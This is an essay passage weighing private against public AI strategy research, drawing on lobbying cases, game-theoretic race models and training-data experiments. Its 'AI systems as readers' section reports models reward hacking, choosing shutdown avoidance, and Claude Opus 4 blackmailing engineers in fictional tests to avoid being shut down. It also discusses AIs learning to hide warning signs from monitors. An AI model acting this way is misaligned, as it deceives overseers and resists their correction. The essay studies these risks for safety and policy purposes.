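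The story comes from one person, who recalled it seven years later and felt obliged not to name the speakers or give details. It is at least plausible, because the speakers' reason, a worry about attention hazards, is a common one.

People with some knowledge of the foundation described its decisions differently. One agreed that "30 years" and "10%" were fair summaries of its position around 2020, but thought they made little difference to its grants for technical research. Donors usually prefer to prepare for early AI because they can do more about it. Suppose a foundation gives early AI a 10% chance and thinks a grant would do ten times as much good if AI comes early as it would otherwise. Early AI then accounts for 53% of the grant's expected benefit.

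Another commenter believed that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described. The commenter cited a public 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation. Karnofsky put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and wrote that this was important to how highly the foundation prioritised AI. If these replies are right, a belief in early AI did influence where the money went, but part of that belief was already public.

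Yudkowsky didn't think this excused the foundation. He compared it to an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. As passengers start to notice someone shouting about lifeboats, the expert announces a 10% chance that the ship will sink as early as next week. He thought that the foundation's measured public statements made the danger seem less urgent, and that only ChatGPT changed people's minds. A commenter replied that the expert was also one of the main people preparing for the ship to sink sooner.

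They are partly talking about different decisions. The foundation could make grants based on whatever its staff believed, but people elsewhere had to plan using what it published. *AI #117*, a 2025 newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, quotes Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it the following year. Nothing shows that the EU got its date from Cotra, or that it would have believed an adviser who named an earlier one. But the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time, so an official who hears a better forecast after the budget is set may have to wait years to use it.

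It is even harder to say what the advisers' silence prevented. OpenAI and DeepMind were already pursuing AGI openly in 2018, so the advisers couldn't have kept that ambition secret. Their forecast might still have impressed investors or governments that ignored the companies' claims. Nobody in the dispute named anyone who stayed out of AI because the advisers kept quiet. There is slightly better evidence that the silence did harm, since even one of the foundation's defenders said that some communities deferred to its views a great deal.

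The same defender also recalled working at a research centre that the foundation funded and asking someone from the foundation what it believed about a particular question. The person declined to answer because the foundation didn't want its grantees to adapt their opinions to its own. The defender found this frustrating and argued that the centre's staff were too opinionated to do so. Yudkowsky, meanwhile, recalled the foundation's staff telling him that MIRI should expect Cotra's and Carlsmith's views to influence its chances of funding. A funder can't keep its grantees independent by withholding its opinions if they can guess those opinions from its reports or hear them from a colleague.

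### Private research that other researchers missed

A few years earlier, a policy researcher had complained that almost nobody was working out which intermediate goals in AI governance were worth pursuing. People at several institutes had told the researcher that the work wasn't happening. The person who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance replied that people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years, but that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already sympathise with its conclusions.

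The policy researcher was an obvious reader for this work but didn't know it existed. Its authors may have had good reasons to keep it private, but doing so kept it from someone who was ready to build on it.

The grantmaker had also spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with the field's veterans and found very little consensus, perhaps less than there had been a few years earlier. This is some evidence that a few well-informed people can't settle strategy among themselves. But the questions were hard, and public work hadn't produced a consensus either, so privacy may not have been the main obstacle.

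### Briefing lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has published unusually detailed figures on its private briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with British politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians sat in the House of Commons, a similar share in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Two ControlAI staff members led most of the briefings.

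ControlAI later briefed more than 140 lawmakers, according to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It also reports that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign, and that the campaign has led to two parliamentary debates. ControlAI did this with fewer than 15 staff. By July 2026, more than 125 lawmakers supported the call for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, according to Fortune (2026).

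These are impressive figures for a small group, but they don't show how many lawmakers changed their minds because of the briefings. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more sympathetic than those who don't. And if half of 140 lawmakers signed up after a briefing, that would account for about 70 supporters, fewer than the 100 or more that ControlAI had by February 2026. Either some joined without a briefing, perhaps because colleagues had joined, or the counts cover different people.

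A lawmaker's support is also not yet a government decision. When the campaign passed 100 supporters, a spokesperson for the department responsible for AI told The Epoch Times that existing rules regulated AI and that the government's position had not changed. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. ControlAI has also advised on an amendment, supported by more than ten MPs, that would let the government order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency.

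Still, a draft bill introduced by an MP is a more definite result than most think tanks can show. The private meetings made it easier to answer each lawmaker's questions, but ControlAI didn't ask lawmakers to rely on secret research. It makes its case openly and asks them to take a public position. Its success is good evidence for talking to officials in private, but little evidence about whether the research itself should be private. The invented memo's author could likewise publish the model and then visit the officials on the list.

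RAND has similarly combined an exercise with a publication. It ran the exercise four times with different participants, who had to advise a president during a huge cyberattack that turned out to come from uncontrolled AI agents. The participants learned from making the decisions themselves. RAND then published a summary for policymakers, which let officials who hadn't taken part read about those decisions.

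### What officials did after reading

Vance mentioned AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, who had recently interviewed Kokotajlo about it (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

People who cared about the story's message disagreed about whether this was a success. One critic thought it had completely failed to make Vance take a pause seriously, and that many readers had taken it as a warning about losing to China. Another reader replied that American officials had worried about competition with China for over a decade before AI 2027, so getting a vice-president not to dismiss a pause immediately was a remarkable achievement. The competition did predate the story, but we can't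 tell whether the story changed Vance's mind at all without knowing how he would have answered before he read it.

By September 2026 Vance was telling AI companies "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop", a remark quoted by ControlAI's head (Miotti, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). But that summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about extinction. AI 2027 may have helped Vance understand these events, or the events alone may have been enough to prompt his remark. The remark also didn't settle the administration's policy, since Trump told the United Nations the same month that "we will only encourage superintelligence" (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

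In August 2026 Kokotajlo made a modest claim for the story, telling Lawfare that it had gone "mega viral" and that he thought it had helped advance the debate. By then his group had published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that probably won't listen.

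Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* allows a rare comparison between private and public warnings, because he had first raised one of its concerns in a memo at OpenAI. In it, he said that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to Fortune (2025), the official reason was that he had leaked internal information, which he described as a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback. He believed he was fired for the memo, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

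Two months later, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that the essay warned that American companies would leak crucial AI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and predicted that superintelligence would become the most important American defence project. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around. A specialist in AI governance told the magazine that its ideas were already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies, and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. If so, insiders had held these views for some time, but the public essay brought them to far more officials.

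An essay can reach officials without persuading them of what its author meant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, expected some general to read the essay and decide it required action. He later worried that people who wanted the United States to race China regardless of the consequences would use it, whatever Aschenbrenner believed. The congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI five months after the essay appeared. This fits Aaronson's worry but doesn't show that the essay led to the call.

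After withholding most of its research for years, MIRI turned to public argument in 2023, encouraged by the response to an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. That year its chief executive attended a Senate forum. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking guests how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argued for an international halt to developing superintelligence.

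A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in Congress. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The proposal resembles the book's, but Common Dreams links the growing concern to warnings from Coxon and other industry insiders. ControlAI had also been sharing its own draft bill with congressional offices from both parties. The book could have influenced the sponsors, the insiders or the voters, but it is impossible to tell from the bill how much credit the book deserves.

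People also use public research in ways its authors didn't arrange. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* uses forecasts for that year to support its call for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems. Kevin Frazier, the Texas law teacher who interviewed Kokotajlo for Lawfare, said he would assign *AI 2040* to his students. Neither use changes a law directly, but an advocate can't quote a memo that only a minister has read, and a student who reads a report now may advise a minister in ten years.

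### Counting the successes

We would expect public research to look more influential than private research, as it does in these cases, even if the two worked equally well. An official who changes course after a confidential briefing has little reason to say so, and the researcher may have promised not to. Researchers who publish a report want donors and readers to know about every official who mentions it. The invented figures below show how large the distortion can be.

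| | Private memos | Public reports |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 100 | 100 |
| Changed a decision | 10 | 10 |
| Changed a decision and became known for it | 1 | 8 |
| Got credit for a decision that would have happened anyway | 0 | 6 |
| Apparent successes | 1 | 14 |

An outside observer would think the public reports were fourteen times as effective as the restricted ones, when the two were equally effective. But private failures are hidden too. A researcher who wants money for confidential briefings can tell a donor about the one minister they persuaded and leave out the nine they didn't, and the donor can't ask the ministers. Open Philanthropy could act on Rethink Priorities' restricted survey as soon as it had the results, but outsiders can't tell which grants it would have made without them.

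A think tank could reduce this problem without revealing its research. Before each briefing, it could record which decision it hoped to change and how likely it thought the outcome it wanted was without its help. An outside auditor could keep these records, compare them with what happened, and publish only the totals. This wouldn't prove that any particular briefing worked, but if the think tank got the outcomes it wanted no more often than it had predicted without its help, it would have little basis for claiming influence.

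### Trust and access

Readers of public research can check its reasoning. When an adviser says privately that AGI is close and won't explain why in detail, the listener can only decide whether to trust the adviser. The listener may then repeat the conclusion without saying where it came from. Suppose a minister thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and three officials each report that it is. If they reached this view separately, and each report is three times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, the minister should become 96% confident. If all three heard it from the same adviser, the minister should be only 75% confident. Citations would have shown the minister that the reports had the same source.

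Publishing doesn't prevent deference either. When shares fell in January 2025 after the release of a Chinese AI model, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said "Leopold says it's fine". But anyone who doubted Leopold Aschenbrenner's general view of AI could read 165 pages of his reasoning and argue with it, as many people did.

People can also profit from private knowledge. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund around the time he published his essay, and it gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. He had published his views, so other investors could copy him. Someone in the dispute over Open Philanthropy claimed that its advisers had also made unusually large profits by betting on faster AI progress than the market expected. There is no sign that the speakers at the 2018 talk kept quiet for this reason. But an adviser who invests on a forecast while asking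 others to keep it confidential has a conflict of interest, and people who haven't been told the forecast can't tell that the conflict exists.

Access to officials is unequal as well. A report carried by Rep. Min's office describes a quiet House roundtable on AI, where lawmakers met academics, AI executives and people deploying AI at large companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the administration was reviving government review of powerful models before release, an idea its officials had once mocked. According to a headline listed on Fortune's *JD Vance* page in May 2026, technology billionaires convinced Trump to back off an executive order on AI. If the headline is right, private persuasion can change decisions, but the people best placed to use it may be those a strategy researcher wants the government to restrain. A researcher without their access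 can at least publish an argument that the billionaires' opponents can use.

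## Whether partial disclosure lowers the hazard

Officials may use strategy research badly, so keeping it from some of them could prevent harm. But they still have to decide what to do, and if they don't know how a race for advanced AI stands, they may guess wrong and take more risks than the facts justify. Researchers have used game theory to work out when such ignorance makes a race safer.

### Racing without knowing the score

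*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

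A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by being the only one to change its safety level.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer safety precautions. When capabilities are public, even a strong team takes fewer precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

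In this model, disaster is sometimes less likely when capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. If *e* and *μ* are both halved, the chance of disaster is 42% with public capabilities and 56% with private ones.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the truth that teams did not know their own capability. Organisations knew what staff and money they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. They would have learned their capability from a convincing forecast of what it takes to build AGI. In the first example, learning this would raise the risk from zero to 33%, even if the forecast revealed nobody's secrets. AI companies now know much more about what their resources can achieve, so they would learn less from a similar forecast.

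### When luck matters

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of beating its rival is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

The number *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 62% of the time when *m* is 5 and 73% when *m* is 10.

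Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the race is always at least as safe when states don't know even their own capabilities as when each knows only its own. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on how decisive the race is (*m*). In their main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, private information is more dangerous in moderately decisive races, but public information is more dangerous once *m* rises above about 6.

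The simplest case to work out by hand is a race in which both states know that they are equally capable. Suppose both choose a safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning would rise by *mε*/4, and it values winning over losing by *es*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and making those wins less safe costs it *ε*/2. The gain and the cost are equal when

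*s* = 2 / (*me*)

With an enmity of 0.9 and an *m* of 5, each state chooses a safety level of 0.44, so the chance of disaster is 56%. The table compares this with a race in which both states know that one leads by 0.72, half the range of possible capabilities.

| Decisiveness | Chance of disaster if states know they are level | Chance of disaster if states know one leads by 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 5 | 56% | 28% |
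| *m* = 10 | 78% | 35% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 20% |

A clear leader can be careful and still expect to win, and a laggard that cuts corners probably won't win. Publishing capabilities therefore lowers the risk in a lopsided race but raises it in a close one. As *m* increases from 5 to 10, the risk rises by 22 percentage points in the level race and by only 7 in the lopsided one, which helps explain why public information is worst when small leads matter a lot. When *m* is below about 2.2, even states that know they are level don't cut corners, because doing so wouldn't improve their chances enough.

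Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build its own. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew it was ahead, so its mistake about Soviet strength can't have been the only reason for the buildup.

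South Africa fits the model better. It secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without starting a race with its rivals, who didn't know how far behind they were. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the model is right. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

### When the secret is a strategy paper

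The models are about knowledge of capabilities, which a strategy paper may not contain. The invented memo, for example, estimates that a nine-month lead would be decisive. In the model, this is a claim about *m*, and the model assumes that both states already agree on *m*.

Suppose two evenly matched states believe *m* is 5, and the memo persuades both that it is 10. They would halve their safety levels, and the chance of disaster would rise from 56% to 78%. This would happen even if the memo were wrong, because states choose how careful to be based on what they believe. A memo that convinced them early leads usually fade would reduce the risk, so keeping it private would be a mistake.

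The formula for *s* suggests that research could also help by reducing enmity. In a level race, only the product of decisiveness and enmity matters, so persuading two governments that they could live with each other's success would do as much good as persuading them that a small lead matters less. If *m* is 10, halving the enmity between them brings the risk back down to 56%.

Sending the memo to only one government doesn't necessarily contain the damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival believes small leads are decisive, even if it doesn't believe this itself. Officials in the other government could therefore react this way without reading the memo, if they heard that their rivals took it seriously.

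The model also has no treaties, so states choose their safety levels separately and can't promise to slow down together. Much strategy research is meant to help governments make such promises, and a paper that both sides can read may give them a common starting point. We can't use the model to judge whether this benefit outweighs the danger of telling states that they are close.

### Whether a restriction holds

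Restricting a paper protects people only for as long as its readers keep it to themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a memo goes to 12 people, and each independently has a 2% chance per year of letting it reach someone who would misuse it. The chance that the memo stays safe is 89% over six months but only 48% over three years. Private circulation is therefore better suited to information that is sensitive only briefly, such as a list of officials who will soon be briefed, than to an idea that will be dangerous for a decade.

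Governments are also better at obtaining secrets than most critics are. Soviet spies probably sped up their country's atomic bomb by a year or two, according to an estimate that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. If a hostile government steals a restricted strategy paper, the restriction no longer prevents the harm the author feared most, but it still keeps out academics who might have corrected the paper.

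Some restricted information about AI strategy has reached people it wasn't meant for. Examples include the planning document that Aschenbrenner says he sent to outside researchers and the outline of the confidential 2018 talk about short timelines. There is no documented case of anyone using a leaked AI strategy paper to cause harm. This is only mildly reassuring, because a government that used a stolen paper would have little reason to admit it.

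Outsiders may also notice the secrecy itself. South Africa refused international inspections of its reactors, which made the United States suspicious enough to embargo nuclear fuel exports to the country. But other countries couldn't tell from the refusal how much progress South Africa had made. Outsiders can similarly infer from a think tank's secrecy that it has found something, but not what it has found.

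It reveals more if people know what the think tank tends to withhold. Suppose it announces a study of how large a decisive lead would be. It would publish 90% of reassuring results but only 20% of alarming ones, and outsiders initially think the two are equally likely. If nothing appears, the chance that the result was alarming is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

A rival government could learn most of what it wanted to know without seeing the study. The think tank could prevent this by deciding, before it knows the answer, whether to publish, but it would then sometimes withhold a result that could have reassured everyone. It would often be simpler not to announce a sensitive study until it is finished.

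### AI systems as readers

Companies train language models on text from the internet, including discussions of how AI might deceive people or resist being shut down. Some researchers worry that models learn to behave as these texts describe. Others worry that a model with bad goals could learn how its developers plan to catch it.

Researchers at Anthropic tested the worry about behaviour in early 2025. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which is when a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a task. They generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one in which Claude often hacked rewards and one in which it never did. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it. They then trained existing models on one set or the other.

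In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. The results were less consistent in smaller models, one of which didn't get worse after training on the first set. When Hu and colleagues gave a model further, more realistic training in how to behave, the most harmful effects disappeared, but some weaker ones remained.

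The result is also less worrying for an individual author because it took so much text. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 44 million words. That is equivalent to 2,200 reports of 20,000 words each, and the models received it in a concentrated dose.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, training small models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

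The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a high-stakes situation and offering a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| What the model read | Situations the artificial documents covered | Other situations |
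|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that writing about AI can influence how a model behaves, but it doesn't show that safety research in particular does. The filter removed news, fiction and general discussion of AI as well as research, and any of these could account for the drop from 45% to 31%. The extra documents about bad behaviour had a fairly small effect, and only in the kinds of situations they described.

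That effect didn't consistently carry over into the finished models either. After Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same further training, the one initially trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained only on ordinary text. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But some of the models given such documents only near the end of their initial training remained worse afterwards. The benefit of documents about good behaviour lasted. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

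Strategy writing contains the kind of material these experiments used. Tice and colleagues based one question on the story *AI 2027*. The question asks an AI designing its successor whether to make the successor loyal to the developers or to the AI itself. But they didn't test whether reading the story changes a model. The artificial documents about bad behaviour came to about two million tokens for each question they covered, equivalent to 75 reports of 20,000 words each.

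An obscure paper would not come close to that amount, but a famous story might, once people have summarised it, argued about it and written sequels. It is still unclear whether the total amount of text matters or its share of the training data. If the share matters, even a famous story may have little effect on a leading model, which is trained on far more text than these small models were.

Anthropic has since linked such text to a failure in its own models. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers up to 96% of the time to avoid being shut down. The company's researchers blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (The Next Web, 2026).

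Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives some of the reasons for this conclusion. The company wondered whether it was accidentally rewarding the behaviour in the later stages of training. When it ran a smaller version of those stages, the behaviour became only slightly less common, which suggested that the model had already learned it and that later training had failed to remove it. This is reasonable evidence about when the model learned the behaviour, but not about which documents were the source. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) emphasises science fiction. If novels and films are mainly responsible, keeping research papers private would make little difference.

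Anthropic reduced its models' blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by giving them documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI systems behaving admirably.

### Keeping threats private

After Hu and colleagues published their results, a forum post considered whether to move all discussion of new AI threats off the public internet. Researchers would instead describe a threat privately to the few people who could act on it. The post concluded that this went too far, and recommended privacy only for threats that nobody had discussed publicly, that took specialist knowledge to recognise, or that would be especially horrific.

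Even under this narrower policy, researchers outside the leading companies would know less about the dangers that insiders took most seriously, and would find it harder to do useful work on them. Developers also can't deliberately train a model to avoid a threat they don't know about. If a researcher tells only three companies about a new danger, a fourth may release a model without testing for it.

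An earlier post argued for broader secrecy because of the worry about detection. If developers write that they will shut down any AI that shows a certain warning sign, an AI that has read that could hide the sign. The post therefore argued that researchers should keep sensitive safety plans off the internet, and said that even private Google Docs might end up in training data.

One objection to secrecy is that a good safety plan should work even if the AI knows about it. One reply is that some good strategies depend on surprise, as in rock-paper-scissors. Another objection is that an AI capable enough to exploit a plan might work it out or steal it even if it is never published. Secrecy is therefore most useful against an AI that can exploit a plan but can't work it out or steal it. Nobody knows how long AI systems will stay in that range.

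Developers could leave such plans out of training data instead of hiding them from everyone. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes removing documents from which a model would learn about its own workings or about methods for detecting and stopping dangerous AI. People could still read and criticise these documents. The proposal suggests that this would barely reduce a model's general ability, and Tice and colleagues' results are consistent with that. After further training, their filtered model averaged 48% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered one.

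Filtering is hard to do completely. A forum can show posts only to logged-in users, or ask crawler operators not to collect them for training, but other sites may quote the posts and some operators may ignore the request. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, reports that models can combine clues that look harmless individually. A developer that checks each document separately may therefore miss what a model could infer from all of them. A model that can search the web may also find a filtered document later.

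A model that knows nothing about AI risk would also be less useful to researchers who want its help with alignment, and to officials who may ask it about the dangers of AI. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and that doing both worked about as well as only adding good ones. Their good examples often described an AI that considered a harmful action and rejected it. Tice and colleagues still think it may be worthwhile to filter out detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

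Most strategy research doesn't need this kind of protection. A paper about export controls or the cost of a treaty contains few ideas that a model could imitate or use to avoid detection. Filtering also wouldn't help with the invented memo, because its dangerous readers are human officials.

### Whether someone else would publish it anyway

Every restriction does less good if other people soon publish the same idea. An author who expects this can estimate how much time a restriction gains. If there is a chance *r* each year that someone else publishes the idea, the average wait is

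1 / *r* years

If someone else has a 30% chance each year of coming up with the idea independently, withholding it delays it by a little over three years on average. If the author shares it with 12 readers who each have a 2% chance per year of leaking it, the average delay falls to about two years. That delay might be very useful if governments are about to sign a treaty, but would achieve little if nobody used the time.

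No good estimate of *r* seems to exist for strategic ideas. Some of them clearly occur to several people, as the memo's thesis did. Several forum posts have proposed keeping alignment research away from AI models, and a commenter on one of them linked to their own post asking almost the same question. These writers probably read many of the same things, so they may not have reached the idea independently. But an author in the same community should still expect other members to have similar ideas.

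Other improvements take much longer, even when everyone can read the earlier work. Armstrong and colleagues published their race model in 2013. Emery-Xu and colleagues' journal article, which shows how much the danger of public information depends on luck, came out ten years later. A few people had probably thought of the objection before then, but that is much easier than solving the new model. Withholding a detailed analysis may therefore delay it for longer than withholding the main idea delays that idea.

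People may also have an idea without using it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet scientists had already discovered that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor, but didn't apply the discovery to their nuclear programme. Hearing that the Americans were using graphite might have shown them which of their own results mattered.

The known examples probably make strategic ideas look more common than they are. We hear about an idea when two people publish it, but not when one person withholds it and nobody else ever thinks of it. Authors could collect better evidence by recording the date of each idea they withhold and guessing how soon someone else will publish it. They could check every year whether anyone had, and eventually publish the waiting times without describing the ideas that were still secret. After a few dozen cases, authors would know roughly how much time they usually gain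 by withholding an idea.
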